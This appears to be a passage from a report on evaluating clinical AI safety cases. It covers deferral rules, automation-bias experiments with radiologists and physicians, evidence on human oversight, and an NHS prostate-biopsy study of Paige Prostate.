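One way to reduce errors is to let the system withhold a recommendation. The simplest case is an image that the software was never meant to read. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for managing the safety of AI in radiology, recommends checking automatically, before analysis, that every image comes from the right type of scanner, shows the right part of the body, was taken with machine settings within set limits, and is clear enough. In Grampian, a check that stopped images from an untested software version would have caught the problem on the first day. In the workflow that Kelly and colleagues propose, a human second reader still takes the cases that the AI cannot process.

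Cardoso and colleagues suggest further checks on the output. A model should estimate its own uncertainty, several independent models could analyse the same image, and the system should hold back a result that breaks a logical rule, for example by giving an organ an impossible volume. The retinal system offers some support for comparing models. When the original version received Spectralis scans, its five tissue maps differed strongly. A rule that withheld the recommendation whenever the maps differed that much could have stopped many of the wrong referrals. De Fauw and colleagues mention automated quality control as a possible use of the five maps but did not test such a rule.

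CoDoC, a method Google researchers published in 2023, also takes account of how accurate the clinician is. It uses past cases for which the AI's score, a clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis are all known to learn at which scores the AI was more accurate than the clinician. It then sends each new case to whichever was more accurate at similar scores. A mid-range AI score is therefore not automatically a reason to defer to the clinician, since clinicians may do no better on such cases.

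Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. It defers the 100 cases it is least certain about to a clinician, and 30 of the errors are among them. The error rate in the remaining 900 cases is 2.2%, down from 5% overall, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the lower figure. But the deferred cases are hard for people too. If the clinician gets 20 of them wrong, there are still 40 errors across all 1,000 cases, a rate of 4%. A safety case should report this total, along with the share of cases the system defers.

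The 20 errors that stay with the system are in cases where it appeared certain. If clinicians learn that the system refers its doubtful cases to them, they may review the others less carefully, even though their review is the only safeguard left for those cases. A retrospective test of deferral on stored images cannot show whether this happens, because it uses opinions that clinicians gave in the past on cases that nobody had marked as difficult. It assumes that they would give the same opinions on a case that arrives with a warning.

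### A language model as the second stage

A large language model can also replace the classification network. It receives the findings as text or a list, sometimes with the patient's history, and writes a recommendation. It can use information that the retinal system ignored, such as age and eyesight. But its output is harder to test, because a recommendation can be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the urgency, and there is no single cut-off to adjust.

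The tests described above also apply here, with some additions. Evaluators could start with findings that experts have confirmed, so that any wrong advice must come from the language model. They could then remove or alter one finding at a time, as with the erased vessel label, and count how often the recommendation changes as it should. Rerunning a case, with the findings in the same order or a different one, would show whether the advice is stable. Someone also has to check each recommendation against the list of findings, in case the model has added a finding that the image analysis never reported.

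The wording of the text passed from the image-analysis model to the language model needs a separate check. If the image-analysis model gives new vessels a probability of 55% and the text reads "new vessels present", the language model receives no information about the uncertainty. It may then write a confident and well-argued letter about a finding that was little better than a guess. A clinician who reads only the letter would have less warning than one who sees the probability.

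## Experiments with clinicians who review AI advice

A test on stored images can measure the AI's errors, but how many reach patients depends on the clinician. At the third handoff, a patient's disease can go undetected if both the AI and the clinician miss it, or if the AI flags it and the clinician dismisses the flag.

P(disease missed) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses | AI misses) + P(AI flags) × P(clinician dismisses | AI flags)

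Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the AI flags 90 of them, and the clinician dismisses 5% of these correct flags. Those dismissals cause 4.5 missed diagnoses on average. The total also depends on how many of the ten unflagged patients the clinician misses.

| Share of unflagged cases the clinician misses | Missed without a flag | Correct flags dismissed | Missed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
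| 60% | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |

The AI alone would have missed ten patients. Review by a clinician who misses 15% of the unflagged cases reduces the total to six. If the clinician misses 60% of them, the total rises to 10.5, which is slightly worse than having no review. The break-even point is 55%, where the clinician finds 4.5 of the AI's misses and rejects 4.5 of its correct flags. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which are another reason to have a clinician and need a similar, separate calculation.

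Clinicians usually miss a far larger share of the cases that the AI missed than of the cases they diagnose without AI. If they miss 15% of cases without AI, the figure to use in the formula is therefore usually far higher than 15%.

### Why both miss the same patients

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out this formula for computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and leaves the decision to a human reader. If the software and the reader examine the images separately, the chance that both overlook a cancer is:

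P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(clinician misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for people, and zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only when the covariance is zero.

| | Cancers | AI misses | Clinician working alone misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
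| Hard | 20 | 8 | 11 | 4.4 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 15 | 4.5 |

Multiplying 10% by 15% gives an expected 1.5 cancers missed by both the AI and the clinician. They actually both miss 4.5, so the covariance is 0.03, and the clinician overlooks 45% of the cancers that the AI overlooked. Adding the 4.5 dismissed flags from the first example gives nine missed patients instead of six. The extra misses occur because the same images are difficult for both the AI and the clinician, not because the AI influenced the clinician.

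Evidence suggests that real readers and software do too. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with CAD and once without. The paper counted a cancer as difficult if at least half the readers missed it without CAD.

| Share of cancers found | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
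|---|---|---|
| The six best readers, without CAD | 92% | 40% |
| The other 44 readers, without CAD | 90% | 29% |
| The software alone | 82% | 27% |

The definition of "difficult" explains the readers' low scores on the difficult cancers, but not the software's. The software's 27% is imprecise because it represents only four of 15 cancers, but the drop from 82% is too large to attribute to chance.

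Better software does not always lead to fewer missed cancers. In a numerical example by Strigini and colleagues, with invented but realistic values, readers using CAD miss 18.9% of cancers in clinical practice. Reducing the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers that figure only to 18.7%, because readers already find most of those cancers without its help. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even with perfect software, readers would miss 16.6%, since they sometimes reject a cancer that the software has marked. A safety case that cites an improvement in the AI's sensitivity should therefore state which cancers the new version finds.

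### How a missing mark affects the reader

The AI can also change how the clinician reads images. Measuring this requires an experiment with images whose diagnosis the researchers already know. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that in a clinical trial, nobody knows which cancers a radiologist has missed unless the cancers turn up later.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the cases with CAD, and 19 others saw them without it.

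| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Readers without CAD missed 54% of the cancers in the bottom row, which is the effect of shared difficulty. Readers with CAD missed 79%. The extra 25 percentage points look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. Readers seem to have treated the absence of a CAD mark as advice that there was no cancer.

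The comparison was not randomised, because the researchers planned the second group only after the first had done surprisingly badly. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, though a large gap remained when these were excluded (33% against 54%). More of the readers with CAD were radiologists, which should, if anything, have improved that group's results.

The readers had used the same software in the earlier trial, where it found most of the cancers. It missed 20 of the 30 cancers in the new set. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. A hospital should not count on its clinicians to notice that an AI has become much worse at finding disease.

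Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, consider complacency too simple an explanation for why some readers do worse with the software, partly because readers in their research could distrust it and still do worse. A reader may stop searching too early. A reader may also find the cancer, hesitate over it, and take the lack of a mark from the software as a sign that it is harmless. Or the reader may be less cautious at the first look, knowing that the software will offer a second chance. False marks can do harm even when the reader does not trust the software, because checking them uses up time and attention, and telling clinicians to be sceptical would do little to help those who have run out of time.

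Average results can hide these effects. The original British trial found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity or specificity. In the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers and lowered that of the six best readers by 14.5 points on the difficult ones. The researchers chose how to divide the readers after seeing the data, and the stronger group was very small, so the 14.5-point estimate could be far off. The result is still a good reason not to treat "no effect on average" as proof that an AI does no harm.

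### Advice that researchers made wrong on purpose

Diagnostic software makes too few mistakes to study in a short experiment, so some researchers add errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

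| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The study had no round without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reported, so part of each gap comes from the help of correct suggestions rather than the harm of wrong ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than a hospital would accept. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns that the figures measure responses to a simulated system and cannot simply be applied to practice.

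In the same year, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were systematically biased, for example by favouring pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were highlighted areas of the X-ray. For a biased model, these areas had little to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician could in principle have noticed that something was wrong.

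| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanation recovered about two of the 11 points lost, and that difference could be due to chance. This experiment does have a baseline without AI, so it shows that clinicians did worse with wrong advice than with no advice.

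A planted error can fall on an image that the clinician would find easy, so it gives a cleaner measure of the AI's influence. Natural errors, the kind that occur in a clinic, tend to fall on hard images. The formula at the start needs the rate for natural errors.

### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so consistently, because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement.

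The radiologists also made the subtler mistake of treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before the X-ray, and a shadow on the image multiplies the odds by four. The probability rises to 31%. If the AI's positive result rests on separate evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, the probability becomes 64%. If the AI has merely reacted to the same shadow, the probability should stay at 31%. Covariance therefore also matters in how clinicians interpret the AI's advice, because agreement feels like confirmation even when the same feature of the image has misled both of them.

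Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using AI. This is a problem for any safety case that depends on combining the two.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 radiologists to find what predicts who benefits from AI. Years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefited, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that experience clearly helped. The tasks differed, and Yu and colleagues had many more participants, so a hospital should be wary of relying on seniority alone.

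Physicians can also fail to use good advice from a large language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians scored 76% with access and 74% without it. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access, so those with access gained only a small part of the model's advantage.

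### Experiments since 2025

The mammography experiments above used old or imaginary software. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested a current commercial product, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it, while a camera tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results published in *Radiology* in July 2026.

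The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, or about ten cancers found compared with five or six. In the terms of the opening example, the reader's miss rate for unflagged cases rose from 29% to 61%, so the pessimistic 60% in the table was plausible.

In the eye-tracking data for these cases, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was 0.02 seconds shorter with AI. These differences seem too small to have made readers miss four or five cancers in 14. Readers may well have looked at some of the cancers and judged them harmless, one of the mechanisms Alberdi and colleagues had proposed.

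Readers did better in the round with AI even on healthy cases that the AI had marked, where specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie describes one such case in which the marks had low suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would raise specificity but lower sensitivity. Every reader did the round without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from that of the order. It also had few cases and an unusually high share of AI errors.

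*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports more favourable results from another recent eye-tracking experiment, in which radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without an approved AI product. Their mean AUC was higher with AI. RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society whose journal published the study, reported that the AI helped radiologists give more of their attention to suspicious areas.

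Both results can be true of the same software. If an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers and readers using it detect four percentage points more of those, they find 3.6 more cancers. If they detect 32 points fewer of the other ten, they miss 3.2 more. Overall detection improves slightly, but patients whose cancer the AI misses are much worse off than they would be without it. A safety case needs both figures because the net gain depends on the AI continuing to miss only one cancer in ten.

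Researchers in Milan also planted wrong recommendations, and radiologists followed them in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

### Advice from language models

Clinicians may find a language model's fluent written recommendation harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

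Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed set still included correct advice on three cases. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the loss on the others was about 28 points. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without AI, so some of the loss comes from not receiving correct advice. The result is still discouraging, because these physicians had recent training and were free to ignore the model.

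Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to separate the AI's influence on doctors from the effect of cases that are hard for both. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw the suggestions in some consultations but not in others, where the assistant ran in the background.

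The doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI visible, compared with 62.3% without it. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The 55.8% therefore includes many errors that the doctors would have made without the AI. The 17-point difference may be due to the AI's influence, but with so few doctors it could also be chance (P = 0.09). The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors had no other reference material, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

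A hospital could use the same design for an image-based system. It would run the AI on some cases without showing clinicians the output, then measure how often the AI and the clinicians made errors on the same cases.

### Attempts to improve the review

**Judgement before AI output.** Strigini and colleagues thought that examining the films before seeing the CAD output (a second read) protects the reader's judgement better than viewing both together (a concurrent read), but they doubted that readers would keep to this order. The 2004 experiment supports that doubt. Its readers were told to look at the films in the normal way first, but they still missed 79% of the cancers that CAD had not marked.

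Requiring clinicians to record an answer before they see the AI's advice is a stronger measure than asking them to form one. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested this requirement with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to enter a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an opinion seems to make people hold on to it, which helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when the clinician's first answer is wrong. Hospitals can also compare the recorded answer with the final one to measure how often the AI changes a clinician's mind, and in which direction.

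**Confidence displays.** After his mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the best test so far, a randomised trial using written cases. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, with the colour set by the average rating of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

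This is a real improvement, though the trial cannot show which of the two additions produced it. The planted errors may also have been easy for the other models to spot. All the models could share a natural error, and the light would then be green. In imaging, a score attached to a mark also gives no warning about a cancer that has no mark.

*The message matters* reports four experiments in which participants looked for cancers in mammograms with a computer's verdict beside them. Participants relied on the verdicts too much in all four experiments, and more so when every image had a verdict than when only some did. Repeated "no cancer" messages seem to be worse than no message, which a hospital should consider before it turns on a green tick for every normal scan.

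*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues, reasonably, that an explanation can help a physician understand and verify a suggested diagnosis, but a plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to check independently. This suggests that whether an explanation makes checking quicker is a better test of it than whether clinicians like it. The tissue map in the retinal system could make checking quicker, but only when the map is right.

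**Training on failures.** Twenty hours of general training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan against wrong AI advice. A more specific warning may work better. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who learned beforehand about the drawbacks of using CAD relied on it less and still benefited from it. That warning covered the software as a whole. Hospitals could also teach pathologists about particular failures, such as the prostate software's trouble with tissue cores that lie close together, and then test whether they catch them.

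None of these measures removes the problem. Recording the clinician's first judgement has an advantage for a safety case because the hospital can enforce it in the software and check it in the logs, but it takes extra time for every patient, including the great majority for whom the AI is right.

### The argument against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The requirement then does harm by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the person who has the last word, and avoid the question of whether to use the algorithm at all. That person may also be blamed for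 errors.

Green wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification. He wrote about government, but his criticism also applies to a hospital that lists "the pathologist makes the final decision" as a risk control but has never measured how many errors the pathologist stops.

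Clinicians often have information that the software lacks, and in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the clinical history improved diagnoses. A clinician can also examine the patient or repeat a poor scan. This is a strong argument for human oversight where the clinician has that information, but it is weak if the clinician sees only an image and the AI's opinion of it.

Imperfect review helps patients only if it adds more correct diagnoses than it removes. The NHS readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed, which nobody would have found otherwise. But with the opening example's figures, a reader with that rate would find 3.9 of the ten missed cancers and dismiss 4.5 correct flags, leaving patients slightly worse off than with the AI alone. If the reader dismissed only 2% of the correct flags, the review would save about two patients in 100. Few studies report both how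 many missed cancers readers find and how many correct flags they dismiss, for the same readers and the same software.

Defenders of oversight can also argue that laboratory experiments exaggerate the danger, since they contain too many errors and no real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* gives this some support. In the trial it describes, physicians used a chatbot's assessments in real consultations, and their notes showed no detectable sign of copying. But the researchers compared notes and did not plant mistakes, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the chatbot is wrong. The danger could also be greater in practice than in the laboratory. Fewer than 1% of women in screening have cancer, and Strigini and colleagues point out that readers may behave differently when disease is so rare. A reader who has just seen hundreds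 of normal images might easily be less alert than one who knows that half the test set has cancer.

Green's argument is convincing against untested oversight, but it does not show that oversight never works, and he does not ask hospitals to remove clinicians. A safety case can meet his demand by crediting the clinician's review with only the protection measured using the same software and reading arrangement.

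That measurement is laborious. To estimate a clinician miss rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points, researchers need roughly this many cancers that the AI has missed:

1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1² ≈ 92

If the AI misses one cancer in ten, a hospital needs about 920 cancers to find 92 that the AI missed. The study by Taib and colleagues had 14 missed cancers, and the 2004 study had 20. Hospitals will probably have to pool their missed cases, or accept a wide margin of uncertainty and assume the worse end.

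### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues proposed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective oversight requires a person with the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions. In a clinic, the conditions a hospital can arrange and check are the clinician's information, skill, time and authority.

A clinician reviewing AI advice needs the original image and the patient's history as well as the recommendation. The clinician also needs to know what the AI did not examine. For example, the message "No suspicious tissue detected" does not show whether the software analysed every slide or failed to load one.

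Skill means being able to find the disease without help. The hospital can test this with cases that the AI has missed. Given the conflicting findings on experience, testing is safer than inferring skill from a job title. The hospital would have to repeat the test, because clinicians who rely on AI for years may lose some of that skill.

Reviewing AI advice can take up time that hospitals often hoped to save. In the Nottingham University experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers took a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. In the Spanish simulation, consultations took 10.7% longer with AI. If a hospital's business case assumes faster reading and its safety case assumes careful review, the hospital may not be able to achieve both.

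Clinicians who have the formal right to overrule the AI may still lack the authority to do so in practice. Habli and colleagues observed that staff who do not feel safe to disagree make a poor safeguard. Small details of the software can have a similar effect, for instance if accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification. A hospital can check for this simply by using its own records. If tests show that an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and clinicians overrule it in 0.5%, then at least nine in ten errors are getting through, even if the procedure gives clinicians the final decision.

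## Trials and studies in working clinics

To find out whether an AI system makes patients better off, researchers have to study it while clinicians use it on real patients, because records of how often clinicians overrule it do not show this. Such a study tests all four handoffs together, including the last, where the clinician's decision has to change the patient's care. If the AI prompts a pathologist to raise a cancer's grade but both grades lead to the same treatment, the patient gains nothing from the new report.

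Live studies also miss some errors that tests on stored images can detect. If the AI and the clinician both clear a patient who has cancer, nobody knows about the error until the cancer is diagnosed.

### Prostate biopsies with and without AI

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of Articulate Pro, the project in which Jia and colleagues carried out their hazard analysis. Specialist pathologists at three NHS centres reported 1,613 cases over about two years from June 2022, 1,049 of them with Paige Prostate. A case is the whole set of biopsies a pathologist reports for one patient. The study introduced the software in four phases.

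| Phase | How the pathologists worked | Cases at sites A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Without AI | 303, 136, 125 |
| 2. Pilot | Second read, for practice | 25, 13, 10 |
| 3. Second read | They locked their own report, then opened the AI output and settled any important disagreement | 250, 136, 11 |
| 4. Concurrent read | They could open the AI output at any time, with no compulsory check | 336, 157, 111 |

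In phase 3, pathologists finished any extra tests before they locked the report. If the AI's result then differed from theirs on whether the patient had cancer, or on the highest grade, they had to order a further stain or ask a colleague before signing. Differences between the two highest grades did not require this step, because they rarely affect the choice of treatment.

Site C stopped after 11 phase 3 cases because the data entry and compulsory checks took too long. The phase 3 results therefore come from 386 cases at the other two sites. A safety case that relies on recording a first judgement should show that the department has time to do this.

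### Twenty-one changed reports

Opening the AI output led to a different final report in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen of these changes were to the grade, and two were from benign to cancer or suspected cancer. Panels at each site, which included pathologists and treating specialists, judged that the change could have affected care in five cases (1.3% of the 386). The table uses grade groups, which run from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 and are simpler than Gleason scores.

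| First report | Final report | Possible effect | What the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade group 3 | Grade group 2 | Active surveillance (monitoring instead of immediate treatment) became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade group 3 | Grade group 4 | Treatment became more likely than watchful waiting | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade group 2 | Grade group 3 | Active surveillance was no longer on offer | Surgery |
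| Benign | Grade group 1 | The patient entered active surveillance | Active surveillance |
| Benign | Suspicious, but not conclusive | A rise in his blood test would lead to another biopsy sooner | Blood tests |

The first patient's new grade allowed him to avoid treatment, but he chose to have it, so the changed report did not change his care. The study did not follow patients long enough to show whether any of the five lived longer or avoided harm.

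Of the 21 changes, 19 were to the grade, and the final grade matched the AI's suggestion in only nine of those. In two cases, the AI proposed a higher grade than the pathologist, but the reviewing colleague chose a lower one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the colleague's second look, with the AI selecting the cases. Pathologists sought second opinions in 158 cases, either by choice or because the protocol required it. A comparison group with second opinions on randomly chosen cases would have shown how well the AI selects cases for review.

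Phase 4, when second opinions were optional, corresponds to everyday use. Browning and colleagues extrapolate the results to all of Britain and estimate that AI could improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year. Their estimate assumes that the benefit would continue without the compulsory check that helped to produce it. It also counts every change as an improvement, although the study had no independent expert panel to judge which report was right.

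For the patient whose report changed from benign to cancer, the pathologist had already seen the tiny suspicious area and thought it was probably benign. The pathologist considered ordering a stain to make sure, but waited for the AI's opinion. The AI flagged the area, and the stain helped to confirm cancer. So the software did not find something that the pathologist had overlooked. Because the pathologist knew that the AI's opinion would follow, the "unaided" report in phase 3 may have been less careful than a report in a hospital with no AI.

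### How accurate the detector looked

The study also compared the detector's output with the final diagnosis, counting a case as diseased if it contained cancer or atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP). ASAP is a small, suspicious-looking area that does not allow a firm diagnosis. The developers had not trained the detector to recognise it as a separate category.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
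|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 3, site A | 204/211 (96.7%) | 23/39 (59.0%) | 23/30 (76.7%) |
| Phase 3, site B | 106/110 (96.4%) | 20/26 (76.9%) | 20/24 (83.3%) |
| Phase 4, site A | 267/269 (99.3%) | 60/67 (89.6%) | 60/62 (96.8%) |
| Phase 4, site B | 123/123 (100%) | 28/34 (82.4%) | 28/28 (100%) |
| Phase 4, site C | 81/85 (95.3%) | 26/26 (100%) | 26/30 (86.7%) |

The software's specificity at site A rose from 59% to 90%, although nobody had retuned it. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases is the most likely reason for the variation between phases. But chance seems an unlikely explanation for such a large rise at site A, even with 39 and 67 cases.

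Part of the improvement may come from the reference standard, which was the final diagnosis of a pathologist who had seen the AI's answer. If the pathologist accepted an AI error, whether a false alarm on a benign case or a missed cancer, the study counted it as a correct result, which made the software look better. Phase 3 had some protection because pathologists had to settle important disagreements by using a stain or consulting a colleague, but phase 4 had none. The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from this bias, but the phase 3 figures are safer to use.

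All eight pathologists who answered the final survey were confident that a case without flags would be benign, or at most contain abnormal cells that are not cancer. They ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the AI's most useful function. But in phase 3, 11 of the 54 cases without flags contained disease, nine of them ASAP and two cancer. The pathologists' confidence was therefore fairly well justified for cancer, but much less so for doubtful areas.

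Another reason for the low negative predictive value is that more than 80% of the phase 3 cases had disease. At the same sensitivity and specificity, about 98% of unflagged cases would be benign in a population where 30% had disease. The hospitals in this study did not have such a population, and an unflagged result there was less reassuring than users believed.

### Quicker reports and fewer stains

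The study compared phase 4 with phase 1 to measure the effect on work. Turnaround time runs from when the laboratory receives the biopsy to when the report is signed.

| Site | Mean turnaround, before and with AI | Adjusted change (95% confidence interval) | Cases with extra stains, before and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 163 and 131 hours | −30.1 hours (−40.7 to −19.5) | 38.9% and 24.1% |
| B | 134 and 140 hours | +6.4 hours (−7.8 to +20.6) | 25.7% and 14.0% |
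| C | 303 and 274 hours | −28.9 hours (−61.1 to +3.4) | 40.0% and 20.7% |

Only site A had a clear reduction in turnaround. At site B, two pathologists report every case in time for the meeting where specialists plan treatment. Because that meeting happens on a fixed day, faster reading cannot bring the decision forward, and the time saved is lost at the fourth handoff.

The fall in extra stains was statistically significant at all three sites after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Browning and colleagues cite CONFIDENT P, a Dutch trial of the same detector that also found fewer requests for extra stains. Similar results in another country make it more likely that the software caused the fall.

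A before-and-after difference can still have other causes. At site C, only two of the four phase 4 pathologists had taken part in phase 1. The share of biopsies taken through the skin under local anaesthetic also changed, rising from 52% to 86% at site C and falling from 51% to 33% at site A. The analysis adjusted for the diagnosis but not for the pathologist or the type of biopsy. Site A's result is more convincing because the same four pathologists took part in both phases and all of them became faster.

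### When the AI decides who gets the stain

In the safety case by Jia and colleagues, the extra stain is one of five controls for a missed cancer. In the live study, pathologists ordered this stain much less often once they had the AI. The safety case must therefore include evidence to establish whether the stains they stopped ordering were unnecessary or would have found cancer.

Browning and colleagues call the avoided tests "unnecessary" in their summary. In the discussion, they say that the fall in requests probably reflects greater certainty with the AI's help and that the pattern of requests needs further analysis. Greater certainty is good for patients only if it is justified, and a pathologist could feel equally certain after a correct all-clear and after a false one.

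The share of patients with each diagnosis did not change significantly between phases 1 and 4, which rules out a large loss of cancers but not a small one. At the phase 1 rates, about 216 of the 604 phase 4 cases would have had extra stains, and 126 did. If extra stains would have revealed a cancer in five of the roughly 90 cases that went without them, the share of patients diagnosed with cancer would fall by less than one percentage point, which the study could not have detected.

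The patient with the tiny tumour shows how the control can fail. His pathologist waited for the AI's output before deciding whether to order the stain. If the AI had not flagged the area, the pathologist might well have reported it as benign without a stain. The stain is supposed to catch cancers that the AI misses, but it offers little protection against them if the pathologist orders it mainly when the AI flags something.

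The safety case could deal with this by no longer counting the stain as a control for a missed cancer. To keep counting it, the hospital would need evidence that pathologists still order stains for doubtful areas when the AI has flagged nothing. Before opening the AI output, pathologists could record whether they would order a stain. In a sample of the cases where they planned a stain but decided against it after seeing the output, the laboratory would do it anyway. By the divide-by-three rule, about 300 such stains without a single cancer would support the claim that fewer than one in 100 of the avoided stains would have found a cancer.

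Only one of the eight surveyed pathologists agreed that the AI might reduce requests for stains, and six were neutral. Their habits seem to have changed without most of them noticing, so a hospital needs to count the requests instead of asking staff about them.

### What the study adds to the safety case

Jia and colleagues gave no evidence for the five lowest-level claims of their argument, but expected the wider evaluation to provide some. The two papers share four authors, so readers can reasonably ask how many of those claims the evaluation provided evidence for.

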